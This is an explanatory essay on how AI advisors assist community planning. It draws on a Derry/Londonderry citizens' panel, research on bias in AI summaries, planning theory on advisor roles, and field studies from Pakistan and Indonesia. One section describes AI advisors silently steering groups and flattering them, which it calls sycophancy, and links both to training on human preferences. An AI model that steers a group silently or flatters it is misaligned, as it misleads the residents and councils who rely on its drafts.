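# How AI advisors should assist local deliberation

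## What is an AI advisor asked to do when a community drafts a plan?

In local deliberation, residents of a town, village or district learn about a public question, discuss it together and decide what they want done. It takes several forms. A planning committee is a standing group of councillors, officials or volunteers that prepares a plan for a place. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) defines participatory budgeting as a process in which citizens propose projects and select the ones that get funding. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. Its members hear from experts, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts more than 800 assemblies and similar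 processes since 1971.

These groups rarely make the final decision. The OECD describes three levels of participation, from information to consultation to engagement. Even at the highest level, where citizens help set the agenda and propose options, public authorities often keep the final decision. A council can adopt an assembly's recommendations, amend them or set them aside. Most councillors will not have sat through the discussions, so they learn what the group wants largely from the written plan.

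Language models now help write that text. An AI advisor is a language model that a group or its staff asks for help with briefing, summarizing, proposing options or drafting. The simplest kind takes minutes, which is already routine in India. In August 2025 the government launched SabhaSaar, a tool that transcribes and summarizes village assemblies. Tech Observer (2026) reported that 115,115 of about 268,000 village councils had generated minutes with it by February 2026. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, has since put the total above 118,000 and says the tool works in 23 languages.

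### What communities already use

The OECD's study with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts them into nine types of application. The table gives the number of cases of each type, from the foundation's short version of the study (2026).

| Type of application | What the tool does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Groups, tags and summarizes large numbers of comments | 15 |
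| Virtual assistance | Answers residents' questions in a chat | 9 |
| Translation | Puts contributions into other languages | 8 |
| Facilitation | Helps to run live discussions and find common ground | 4 |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text, or text into speech | 3 |
| Moderation | Filters out spam and hate speech | 3 |
| Simulation | Produces images or scenarios of possible outcomes | 3 |
| Participation architecture | Structures an online platform, for example by mapping opinions | 3 |
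| Information development | Writes and adapts texts, images and videos | 2 |

Bogotá's chatbot, Chatico, is a typical virtual assistant. It helps residents, over WhatsApp, to use the city's participation platform or report corruption. In 2024, Cambridge, England, used a sense-making tool to analyze residents' written comments on design rules for its northern neighborhoods. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool halved the time the analysis took.

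The researchers found their cases through desk research, and the OECD says the findings do not generalize to all uses of AI in participation. Of the 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, most of them local. The table makes drafting look rarer than it is. Only two cases fall under information development, but the Cambridge tool and several others in the study also generate reports. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, judge that drafting is perhaps what large language models currently do best in policymaking.

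### One plan, from briefing to vote

In Derry/Londonderry, Northern Ireland, many people from the two main communities still live and go to school separately. In April 2025 the peacebuilding charity Co-operation Ireland gathered 30 residents there for three days and asked them how to make the city safer and more inclusive. Its report, *How Could We Make Derry/Londonderry a Safer and More Inclusive Space* (2025), describes the panel almost hour by hour. The facilitators used Echo, an AI tool from the Dutch start-up Dembrane that transcribes conversations, identifies topics and drafts reports.

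A plan begins with a briefing. In Derry, people did the briefing, and the panel heard from a domestic violence center, an architect, the police, a Muslim association and others. The organizers had divided the subject into sub-themes and looked for a speaker on each, but some of the people they wanted could not come. When staff ask a model to write the briefing, the group starts from the facts and comparisons in the model's output. Fourie and colleagues point out that whatever is missing from a model's training data is largely missing from its output. Readers will struggle to notice such a gap unless they already know what is missing.

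The residents' own views come next. Echo recorded the tables in Derry without labeling who was speaking, which made people feel safer, according to *Voice Matters*, a case study from People Powered, a group that promotes citizen participation. But an unlabeled transcript cannot show whether five remarks about flags came from five people or from one. Who attended probably mattered more. Invitations went to 10,500 households and 134 people replied. The final panel had nobody aged 16 to 21, although the census target for that group was 9.5 percent. Young people still came first in the panel's later list of needs, so older residents were speaking for them. The OECD also warns that when a tool must translate or sort comments, models work less well in languages with little training text, and what people say in those languages may count for less.

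The next task is summarizing what people said, the stage where researchers have measured bias most directly. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions of policy and technology from people in the United States. Models summarized the opinions, and 4,500 other people each wrote down their own view and rated a summary, partly on how well it captured that view. The researchers trained an automatic judge on these ratings and used it to score 18 models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions in the input affected the result. The judge is imprecise, with a correlation of about 0.48 with individual human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). General-purpose models did worse as judges, never getting above 0.4, so asking a second chatbot whether the first one's summary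 is fair is a weak check. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes how models use long inputs unevenly, often neglecting the middle, so a speaker in a debate can be left out of the summary because of when they spoke.

As a safeguard, the facilitators in Derry shared the emerging findings after each day, and participants could read printed summaries and correct what the tool had missed or misheard. The program's coordinator, Ireland Twiggs, told People Powered that the technology served as a "neutral third voice". Twiggs had run earlier panels without it and saw a clear improvement. But nobody ran a comparison, and the research on summaries suggests that the residents' corrections account for much of the improvement. Corrections also work better for errors than for omissions. When the British government tested its own tool, Consult, on a Scottish consultation, the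 OECD notes that the tool identified themes well but struggled to identify missing ones. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* explains that WeVis, a Thai civic technology group, refuses to let AI summarize discussions because minority views disappear. The group instead uses AI to help people navigate everything that was said.

Derry's record shows how a subject can drop out when a summary is turned into a list of options. On the first day, residents called reliable night transport "a precondition for people being safe". On the second, transport was among the key priorities. The detailed work then followed five themes: mental health and addiction, poverty and jobs, housing, education, and community trust. No group focused on transport, and none of the ten final recommendations mentions it. Nothing suggests that Echo was to blame. Residents may have changed their minds, or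 a proposal about buses may have won few votes. But sorting issues into themes strongly influences what people later vote on, and sense-making tools do that sorting.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) shows why a group's approval does not fully solve this problem. People in that study wrote alongside an AI assistant with a built-in opinion. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could weigh only the suggestions the assistant presented. The researchers compare this to the way news media shape which issues the public thinks important. They caution that the work is not strictly causal and applies most strongly to assistants with an opinion. Some processes filter ideas on purpose. The MJ, a local government magazine, describes a trial with English councils in which a platform's AI looks for points of consensus among ideas from the wider public, and a panel of 100 residents then refines the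 most promising ones. An idea that matters enormously to a few people could fail at the first step, though the organizers send the draft recommendations back to the public for comment.

The wording of a draft can change its meaning. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared how readers perceived the same writers through their own words and through AI-assisted text. It found distortions even though the writers had edited and approved the AI-assisted text. For group documents, the OECD worries about consensus statements that flatten a debate into "central options". People also shift the emphasis when they draft. In the joint statement at the front of the Derry report, a working group of panel members asked for safe public spaces for women and girls and sustained support for families and caregivers, neither of which is among the ten recommendations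 that came out of the vote.

Last, the group appraises the proposals. The Derry panel walked around the room, commented on each proposal and stuck dots on its favorites. Participatory budgeting may produce far too many proposals for that, so somebody must make a shortlist. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) tests a method that ranks projects by how many votes a model predicts they will get. The paper concedes that this favors the status quo, because a project that won money last time would score high again. It also notes, fairly, that the alternative is often a committee of volunteers with loosely specified aims.

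If the group asks a model to compare options directly, the wording of the question can change the answer. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The models chose the safe option more often when the question was worded in terms of lives saved than lives lost. Letting them look up more information before choosing narrowed this gap for most models, but brought it within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and information limit. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The researchers advise users to test their own model with the question worded more than one way, which a town clerk could do in a few minutes.

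Some of the risks the OECD identifies can arise at more than one stage. Many people assume AI output is neutral and stop checking it. Residents without good internet access or digital skills may drop out of a process that runs on AI. Officials might consult simulated citizens instead of real ones, and people who remember earlier failures of government algorithms may reject the process entirely. The OECD also counts not using AI as a risk, because some towns won't hold a consultation at all if they have to analyze every comment by hand.

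### Steering, deference and sycophancy

Steering means moving a group's plan toward an option the group did not ask for, openly or silently. It can be unintentional, as when a summary omits the minority's view. Deference means carrying out the group's choice even where the advisor would have chosen otherwise. A deferential advisor can raise an objection and then write the plan as the group wants it. Sycophancy, which is easy to confuse with deference, means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them, for example by withholding an objection to their plan.

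The way developers train language models pushes toward both steering and sycophancy. Fourie and colleagues describe three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next or missing word in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers train it on smaller sets of examples to follow instructions or handle a particular task. In alignment, they adjust it toward human preferences and safety requirements. The first stage makes common ideas more likely in the output than rare ones, which is a reason to expect a standard plan even where a place needs an unusual one. The last stage usually relies on human feedback, which trains the model to produce output that annotators prefer (Sharoff 2026, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*), and people often prefer agreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes the same point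 about groups, where the equal voice and reasoned justification that good deliberation needs may clash with people's preferences for validation and for avoiding conflict.

An AI advisor helping a community draft a plan has to decide how far to steer the group toward what experts would choose and how far to write what the group says it wants. It can combine the two to different degrees, acting as a drafter, expert advocate, honest broker or mediator. The group's wishes may also change as its members learn more, which deliberative polls try to measure. The expert-optimal option, the one that scores best on the measure specialists use, isn't a neutral standard either, because somebody chose what to measure.

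The Derry panel's fourth recommendation was three to five years of lower business rates for new firms. An advisor drafting it might find that the available research indicates most of the money would go to firms that would have opened anyway. If the advisor turned the proposal into a grant for repairing derelict buildings, the residents would send the council a plan they never chose. It could instead write a clear, persuasive case for the rate cut and leave out the research, but then the residents would find out about the problem after the council had spent the money.

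## When experts and residents disagree, what is an advisor for?

A single disagreement can have many parts, as a hypothetical example shows. A town has money for one of three projects: bigger drains under the main street, repairs to the community hall, or a riverside path with a basin that holds floodwater. The town's engineers score each project from 0 to 100 on flood damage avoided, everyday use and ease of upkeep. They multiply each score by a weight for how much that quality matters, then add up the results to compare the projects.

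The engineers give flood damage a weight of 0.6 and the other two qualities 0.2 each. The residents want something they will use every week, so they give everyday use 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

| Project | Flood damage avoided | Everyday use | Ease of upkeep | Total, engineers' weights | Total, residents' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage | 90 | 20 | 50 | 68 | 40 |
| Hall repair | 10 | 80 | 60 | 34 | 62 |
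| Riverside path | 60 | 60 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

With the engineers' weights, drainage scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 68. So the engineers want the drains and the residents want the hall. This looks like simply a clash of priorities, and an advisor might conclude that the only question left is whose weights should count.

Then two of the scores turn out to be wrong. People who live by the river know that the floods start at a blockage upstream, where the new drains would not reach. That cuts the flood score for drainage from 90 to 50. A surveyor finds that half of the hall is unusable and that the repair money will not fix it, which cuts its score for everyday use from 80 to 50. Drainage now gets 44 with the engineers' weights and 32 with the residents', and the hall gets 28 and 44. The path still gets 56 with both, so both groups should now prefer it, even though neither has changed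 its weights.

The numbers in this example were chosen to make this point. Drainage stays ahead of the path under the engineers' weights as long as its flood score is above 70, and the hall does under the residents' weights as long as its score for everyday use is above 70. If both scores had fallen only to 75, each group would still have preferred its first choice, by 59 to 56, even with everyone having the facts right. Real disputes over weights often continue like this after the facts are corrected.

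### Facts, values and limits

The town disagreed about facts (what the drains would do) and about values (how much flood protection matters compared with a place to meet). People can also disagree about limits, meaning what the town is allowed or able to do. If the money comes from a grant that pays only for flood protection, the hall is ineligible whatever weights the town uses to score it, so limits don't belong in the scoring.

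Experts and residents may disagree about facts, values, or what the rules allow, and an advisor has to handle each kind of disagreement differently. If they disagree about facts, somebody needs to go and look, and the people who live by the river may know more than the engineers. Somebody with the right to decide has to resolve a dispute over values, because checking the facts won't settle it. When someone claims that a rule limits the options, the advisor needs to read the actual rule, because officials sometimes present a choice as a limit.

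Two cases in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) show the difference. Both come from Model Cities, a 1960s American federal program for poor urban neighborhoods. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops badly needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a check. Planners and residents then agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners had misunderstood what the shops did, and talking with residents was enough to correct the mistake.

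In Providence, Rhode Island, the city proposed six small playgrounds, four of them in the white part of a neighborhood that was half black and half white. Several black representatives objected that this was unfair. An official treated the objection as a question about what was possible and replied with a long technical account of land costs and available sites. Most of the residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting could see that the available money would have allowed a fairer distribution.

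Sorting a dispute into facts and values is harder than these cases suggest. The political scientist Roger Pielke imagines 50 people in an auditorium. If a tornado is coming, they more or less know what to do once they learn when and where it will strike. If they have to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of new knowledge will bring them to agree. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, objects in a review for American Scientist (2008) that the line between the two kinds of question keeps moving. Because of climate research, for instance, evidence now constrains choices that people once saw as matters of lifestyle. In the invented town, too, a dispute that seemed to be about values disappeared once people knew about the blockage and the state of the hall. An advisor who decides on the first evening that a dispute is about values may stop looking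 for the fact that would resolve it.

### Who should decide?

Planners have argued about their own role since at least the 1960s. Arnstein argued that participation is an empty ritual unless it redistributes power, and ranked types of participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power residents have. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents' support or to "cure" them of their supposed failings. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can hear and be heard, but officials still make the decisions. Residents have real power only on the top three. In a partnership they negotiate with officials, under delegated power they have the dominant say over a plan, and under citizen control they run the program.

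An expert's job therefore depends on who hires them. Residents of one Philadelphia neighborhood won a contract worth more than $20,000 a month and used part of the money to pay their own planners and technicians. Their organization could draw up its own plans, and the city's agency had to settle any differences with the organization before sending a plan to the council. Elsewhere, residents who attended three to five meetings a week did not realize that they could refuse technical help from city staff they distrusted.

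The main objection is that the ladder measures who decides, not how well they decide. Arnstein fairly lists the criticisms that community control may cost more, work less efficiently, let opportunists in the community take advantage, and leave residents in charge of programs with too little money to succeed. Arnstein takes these criticisms seriously but weighs them against the view of embittered residents that every other approach has failed. That view answers the complaint about officials better than the one about quality. Field studies suggest that how residents' control affects quality depends partly on how technical the choice is.

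Arnstein's evidence also gives a reason not to take residents' first answers at face value. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was on offer, and assumed they might get something if they asked for something small. Arnstein suspects the mothers would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible.

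### The planner as advocate, and as mediator

Paul Davidoff, a planner with a law degree, wanted planners to take sides. At the time, a city's planning agency normally produced the only plan, and the public could accept it or have no plan. *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (Davidoff, 1965) proposed that interest groups produce their own plans, each with a planner who argued the group's case as a lawyer would. Each plan would resemble a legal brief, with reasons for the group's proposals and against rival ones, and the planner would look for bias in the other side's information.

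Davidoff's advocate planner helps the client group clarify its ideas, tells its members what their legal rights are and may try to change their minds. But the planner answers to the group, and the plan expresses the group's views.

This rests on Davidoff's claim that the right course of action is "always a matter of choice, never of fact". That is too strong, since the location of a blockage is a fact and can decide which project a town should build. But the claim is right about the weights, because no engineering result shows that flood damage deserves a weight of 0.6. Davidoff also has good reason to say that nobody can evaluate a plan from a neutral position.

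One weakness of the comparison with lawyers is that a judge must hear both sides and apply the same rules to them, while a town council has no such duty toward rival plans. *Advocacy Planning as a Bridge Between the Professional and the Political* (Marris, 1994) discusses the difference between legal advocacy and democratic politics. A developer can also afford more planners than a tenants' group can. Davidoff knew that low-income groups had the greatest need for planners and the least money to pay them.

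Even so, advocacy planning has a fairly good record. In *Advocacy planning*, Sager (2022) looked for every well-described case published in English between 1980 and 2020 and found twenty. In the great majority, the community at least partly achieved its goals. But this doesn't show what the communities would have achieved without a planner, and researchers may be more likely to write up successful campaigns. Sager also found that practice differed from what theorists had expected, including in how much the process involved and empowered residents. The planners in these cases came from outside the communities they served. Sager notes that such planners may also be pursuing a cause of their own, such as protecting the natural environment, and that it can be hard to tell which commitment comes first.

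Other planners thought the job was to get people to reason together. John Forester and Patsy Healey were among those who developed this approach, called communicative planning, in the 1980s and early 1990s. They and their colleagues learned about planning largely by watching planners at work, according to Planetizen's *JPER's Top Cited Articles*. The theory draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Language, participation and inclusivity in the urban planning process in Mzuzu City* (2025) explains that, for Habermas, communication requires people to speak comprehensibly, truthfully, sincerely and legitimately. The official in Providence failed to meet at least the first requirement, to speak comprehensibly.

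In *Planning in the Face of Power*, Forester (1982) describes how people use information and misinformation to influence a plan, and sets out five perspectives a planner can take, each with its own approach to information. Beyond chairing the meeting, his planner has a duty to expose misinformation and to bring in people with less power. When 38 Seattle neighborhoods drew up their own plans in the 1990s, professional planners worked mainly as mediators.

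The best-known objection comes from the Danish scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who wrote of a "dark side" of planning. He argues that communicative planners study how people ought to reason together and miss how decisions are really made. People with power can ignore a good argument, and they can also influence which studies get funding and which reasons people at a meeting take seriously. Fainstein (2000) lists this dispute among the main disagreements in planning theory.

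The charge is not entirely fair to Forester, who writes about power constantly. In a passage that Hillier quotes, Forester grants that planners have little influence over who owns what, but says they can still influence whether citizens can take part and organize. This reply covers only planners' own power. A landowner who can wait for the talks to collapse doesn't need to reason with anyone. The residents in Providence also agreed, so agreement proves less than a mediator might hope.

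### The honest broker

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke describes four roles for scientists who advise governments, but the roles apply to planners as well. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, retells Pielke's illustration, in which a visitor wants advice on where to eat. A pure scientist hands over research on nutrition. A science arbiter answers specific questions, such as where to find the nearest vegan restaurant. An issue advocate tries to persuade the visitor to eat at a particular place. An honest broker describes all the relevant restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor.

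Pielke accepts open advocacy, which a healthy democracy needs, but objects to the "stealth issue advocate," who disguises advocacy as science. The engineers in the invented town would fit that description if they announced that drainage had "scored 68" without mentioning the weights. This would also be silent steering, even though every number was correct.

Pielke admits that the honest broker's job is very hard for one person to do, because experts disagree about what the science shows and what the options are, and everyone has biases. He thinks committees do it best. Four decades before Pielke's book, Davidoff argued that inventing alternatives to its own plan was too great a burden for a planning agency, and that in practice agencies had not been equally enthusiastic about every option. He preferred each option to come from people who believed in it.

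Jasanoff further objects that experts make value judgments when they decide what information to collect, so even a complete and accurate list of options reflects somebody's priorities. A longer list is also not always better. In 1984, for example, a British commission recommended banning experiments on embryos after 14 days. Narrowing the options in this way gave a bitterly divided public a boundary that people could accept. Jasanoff would like experts to be honest brokers of the science itself, open about the limits of their information and their uncertainty.

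This last suggestion seems right for a town too, but somebody still has to choose a few options to list, because the number of things a town could build is practically endless. An honest broker can explain how those options were chosen and ask what is missing.

### Can residents choose the ends and experts the means?

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims and the rest of the state should work out how to achieve them. These aims include rights and other procedural values as well as outcomes. Citizens should also choose the trade-offs between their aims, precisely enough to guide policy. They may not choose aims that conflict with the values democracy itself rests on.

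There are two good reasons for dividing the work this way. Citizens have jobs and can't also master economics or hydrology. And although some people may be wiser than others about what a society should aim at, there is no way to identify them that everyone could accept. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, quotes Christiano's image of citizens in the "driver's seat". Knowledge reaches citizens through a chain of people who partly understand one another. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains the gist to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public.

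In the invented town, Christiano's division would mean that the residents set the weights and the engineers set the scores. The residents' weights are trade-offs in Christiano's sense, because they make one point of everyday use worth three points of flood protection. The scores are predictions, which engineers are usually better at making. Under this division, the town would have chosen the hall at first and the path after the corrections.

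But the division doesn't always hold. Only the residents knew about the blockage. The engineers' scores also contain value judgments that nobody voted on. If they measure flood damage in money, protecting ten expensive houses might score higher than protecting thirty cheap ones, and counting households would reverse the order. Residents who gave "flood damage avoided" a weight of 0.2 would not know which measure they had weighted.

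Roussos finds value questions like these at every stage of a decision. Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell holds the consequence. To value an option, they multiply the desirability of each consequence by its probability and add up the results. Roussos points out that in practice scientists help to decide what the question is, which possibilities matter and which options go into the table, although people tend to assume that they supply only the probabilities.

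Roussos illustrates this with a simplified version of London's flood barrier, in which officials plan a replacement as the sea rises. They call a barrier safe if it protects the city against a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. Scientists then estimate how far the sea may rise, and from these estimates the officials get two designs, one for a rise of up to 70 centimeters and a more expensive one for larger rises. By choosing their definition of safety, which looks technical, the officials settle how much risk Londoners will live with and how much they will pay to reduce it. Different estimates would also have given the officials different designs to choose from.

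Experts also don't reliably keep to the question they were assigned. Roussos describes a case from Jasanoff's research in which scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency had instructions to assess the safety of one pesticide, but ended up considering what farmers would use in its place and what a ban would mean for later cases. These considerations were sensible and hard to avoid, but they went well beyond whether the pesticide was safe.

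People also care about means for their own sake. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), a critical blog post, describes Christiano's voters as choosing values but not policies, because they know too little to judge between free trade and protectionism. The two policies put different people out of work, and voters may care who loses their job even if total income is the same. Christiano could reply that this is one more aim for citizens to choose. But citizens would then have to foresee every side effect they might object to before seeing any plan.

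Ivanković adds that whoever words the question influences which aims people express. People, like language models, answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and every question has to be worded somehow. Ivanković proposes bringing in experts on framing, who could, for example, remove the parts of a referendum question likely to trigger a known bias. Those experts would need oversight too, because they could use the same knowledge to push people toward the answer the experts prefer.

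Christiano now considers the model incomplete, for a different reason. Citizens who set the aims also need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing them. That takes knowledge, and richer and better-educated people tend to have more of it. For a town, this means someone has to explain to residents how the final plan serves what they asked for.

The division works better as a rule about who decides what than as a limit on what each side may discuss. Residents make the final decision on the weights. The engineers' scores stand unless someone, who may be a person living by the river, gives a reason to change them. When a score depends on a value judgment, such as whether to count money or households, the engineers should put that choice to the residents.

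### Four roles for an advisor

The roles that a human or AI advisor can take differ mainly in what the advisor treats as settled. Two of Pielke's roles, the pure scientist and the science arbiter, do not need separate treatment here, because an advisor in any role should answer factual questions truthfully.

A drafter treats the group's choice as settled and writes what the group wants. The role comes from the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder, where residents employ their own technicians, and from Davidoff's planner, who answers to a client. Given the first set of scores, a drafter working for the residents would write the best case it could for the hall. It could raise objections first, but if nobody had sent for a surveyor, the application would go out with the mistake in it.

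An expert advocate treats the measure as settled and argues for whichever option does best on it. This is Pielke's issue advocate, and it also fits Davidoff's demand that planners openly affirm their own values. Using the engineers' weights, an expert advocate would argue for the drains. That is respectable as long as the advocate tells the town about the weights, but here it would have been bad advice because the advocate would have started arguing before anyone asked the people by the river.

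An honest broker would leave the choice of weights to the town. It would show the town all three projects with both sets of totals and explain what the town would give up by choosing each one. It could also work out that, even with the engineers' weights, drainage loses its lead if its flood score is below 70, so the town would know to check that score before voting.

A mediator assumes that the group must decide together, and looks for a proposal or wording that all its members can accept. Communicative planning gives planners this role. A mediator might have suggested the riverside path on the first evening, since it was already both groups' second choice. The town would have ended up with the right project without learning about the blockage or the hall. With slightly different numbers, the compromise could have rested on a mistake both sides shared, and once they agreed, nobody would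 have had a reason to look for it.

Most advisors combine these roles. Pielke advises students that discussing their role openly matters more than which one they choose. Such openness is harder in a written document, where the role can change between paragraphs. A briefing that describes the three projects evenly and then recommends the drains has moved from honest brokering to expert advocacy, and residents may trust the recommendation because they found the descriptions fair.

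## Do plans turn out better when residents decide?

Development agencies have spent heavily in the belief that plans turn out better when residents decide. In *Localizing development*, Mansuri and Rao (2012) put the World Bank's spending on local participatory development at almost $85 billion over a decade. They distinguish organic participation, in which civic activists press for change themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor sets up. In most of the Bank's participatory projects, Mansuri and Rao found too little attention to local conditions and too little monitoring to learn much from the results.

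The few studies that measured results carefully all concern induced participation, which is also what a council sets up when it gives a residents' committee an AI advisor. Where residents in these studies did worse on a measure chosen by experts, they may have done the job badly or been pursuing goals that the measure didn't capture.

### Upkeep in the mountains of Pakistan

Khwaja (2009), in *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, studied 132 infrastructure projects in 99 communities in Baltistan, in the far north of Pakistan. An outside organization had helped build each project, usually the local government or the Aga Khan Rural Support Program, a non-governmental organization (NGO), but the community alone was responsible for repairs afterward. Winter temperatures there fall to −20°C and floods and landslides are frequent, so a road or irrigation channel can be in bad shape within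 a year if nobody maintains it. A project's condition is therefore a fair measure of how well people in the community worked together.

Khwaja's surveyors asked residents who had taken part in which decisions, and scored each project's maintenance on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Where participation was 10 percentage points higher in non-technical decisions, such as what type of project to build and what rules to set for its use, the maintenance score was about 6 points higher. Where participation was 10 percentage points higher in technical decisions, such as the project's design and scale, the score was about 4 points lower.

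Comparing one village with another could not have shown this reliably. People in a close-knit village might attend more meetings and also mend more channels, even if the meetings had no effect on the channels. Khwaja therefore relied on 33 communities that each had two suitable projects, and compared the two projects within each community. Let M be a project's maintenance score, P the level of participation, c everything about the community that is the same for both projects, and e everything else. Then:

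M₁ = c + bP₁ + e₁

M₂ = c + bP₂ + e₂

Subtracting the first line from the second gives M₂ − M₁ = b(P₂ − P₁) + (e₂ − e₁). The term c, which includes the community's trust, wealth and history, cancels out, and b is the effect Khwaja wanted to estimate. The full equation has separate terms for the two kinds of decision and also controls for the project's type, age, complexity and several other features.

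The level of resident participation in each project was still not randomly assigned, so factors in e could bias the estimates. For example, a design that was going badly might have drawn residents into technical arguments and also made the project harder to maintain. Khwaja tested a version of this by adding controls for outside funding and for faults in the original design. The estimates stayed similar in size, but neither was statistically significant at the 10 percent level, which both only just meet in the main analysis of only 64 projects. Across all 132 projects, without the within-community comparison, the effects are about half as large but statistically firmer, so their directions are more believable than their exact sizes.

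People might also falsely claim to have taken part in projects that turned out well. Khwaja found no sign of this. Residents who rated a project more highly than their neighbors did were no more likely to report having taken part. Such claims would in any case have made participation in technical decisions look better than it was.

The maintenance score averages three things: how much of the original structure was still in good condition, how well the project served its purpose, and how much of the necessary repair work people had done. Khwaja chose the measure but based it on both engineers' inspections and residents' answers. An engineer might mark down a channel because nobody had repaired its wall with cement, even though residents had correctly judged that mud and stones would hold at the channel's low water pressure. But engineers and residents both want a channel to carry water, so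 a lower score mostly means the project worked less well. The score doesn't show whether the village had picked the project it most needed.

In *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?*, Khwaja (2004) uses an idea from the economics of property rights to explain why participation would help with one kind of decision and hurt with another. If two parties both put effort into an asset, and no contract can specify how much, the party whose effort matters more should own it. Khwaja treats the right to make a decision as the asset. Residents who take part share information, but they also gain influence over the decision. The outside agency loses influence and has less reason to work hard on it.

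In a simplified model, residents have a share s of the influence over a decision, the agency has the rest, and each side's effort is proportional to its influence. If residents' effort is worth r and the agency's is worth a, the quality of the decision is rs + a(1 − s). Giving residents more influence therefore improves the decision when r is larger than a and makes it worse when r is smaller. Residents' effort probably matters more for deciding who gets water on which day, and the agency's for deciding how steep the channel should be.

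Residents' knowledge can also show that a technically good design will fail. In one well-off community, people ran private water pumps successfully but let a shared pump break down. They could afford to maintain it but would not contribute because they could not tell where their money went. An engineer comparing pumps by price and output would miss this distrust. More broadly in Khwaja's data, projects that needed cash, skilled labor or unfamiliar methods had clearly lower maintenance scores, and Khwaja's fieldwork suggests that distrust explains this better than poverty does.

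### Who counts as poor?

In 2005, Indonesia launched a national program of cash payments to poor households. The list of recipients caused so much anger that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) report a trial they ran with the government to compare ways of drawing up such a list. They picked one neighborhood, with 54 households on average, in each of 640 villages and assigned it by lottery to one of three methods.

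In 209 neighborhoods, officials used a statistical test. They went door to door recording 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof, whether it owned a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. A formula used these facts to predict how much each household consumed, and the households with the lowest predictions got the money. In another 214, residents ranked the households at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other, then drew cards with the households' names in random order, and residents decided where on the string each card belonged. The remaining 217 neighborhoods used a hybrid method, in which residents ranked the households and officials then applied the test to those ranked poorest.

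Like the government, the researchers measured success by consumption, counting a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. They counted an error when a poor household got nothing or a better-off one got the money. The residents' lists had an error rate about 3 percentage points, or about a tenth, higher than the test's. No method was very accurate, and 53 percent of poor households across the whole trial got nothing. For the very poorest, the residents' lists did at least as well as the test. Simulations suggested that the choice of method would not make a significant difference to the national poverty rate.

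The hybrid method also had an error rate about 3 percentage points higher than the test's. It was the most expensive of the three, at $213 per village including residents' time, compared with $153 for the test and $110 for the meeting.

Residents were much happier with the lists they had made themselves. They made 60 percent fewer complaints than residents whose lists came from the test, and officials had far less trouble handing out the money.

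The researchers then looked into why the residents' lists matched consumption less well. To test for favoritism, they had the neighborhood head invite no more than seven people, mostly local leaders, in half of the neighborhoods with meetings. The error rate was the same as when everyone could come. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get onto a list that residents drew up, whatever their income.

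Tiredness made residents' rankings less accurate. The cards came up in random order, so the researchers could compare households that residents discussed early with those they discussed late. Residents were more accurate than the test at the start of the meeting, but their accuracy fell as it went on. The ranking took 1 hour and 40 minutes on average. This decline was a real loss of effectiveness, because a ranking residents made when tired presumably also fits their own idea of poverty less well.

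But most of the gap seems to arise because residents define poverty differently from the government. Before the trial, the researchers had asked households to rank some of their neighbors and to place themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest. The meetings' lists matched both the rankings and the self-placements better than the test's lists did. Ignorance is not a good explanation, because residents also knew things about their neighbors' consumption that the 49 facts did not capture. They gave extra weight to how much a household could earn, and considered a widow's household poorer than another household with the same consumption. Including a widow who consumed slightly too much was an error by the government's measure, but her neighbors probably thought the list was meant for people like her.

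The payment in the original trial was only about $3, little more than a day's wage, so nobody had much reason to fight or lie for a place. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that trial, reports a second experiment with more at stake. In it, 100 villages chose who would get payments worth almost $1,000 over six years, and 200 villages used the statistical test. This time, officials showed residents the test's list for about three quarters of the places and let them add and remove names. Later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Indonesia had village governments across the country choose recipients, and more than 8 million households received money.

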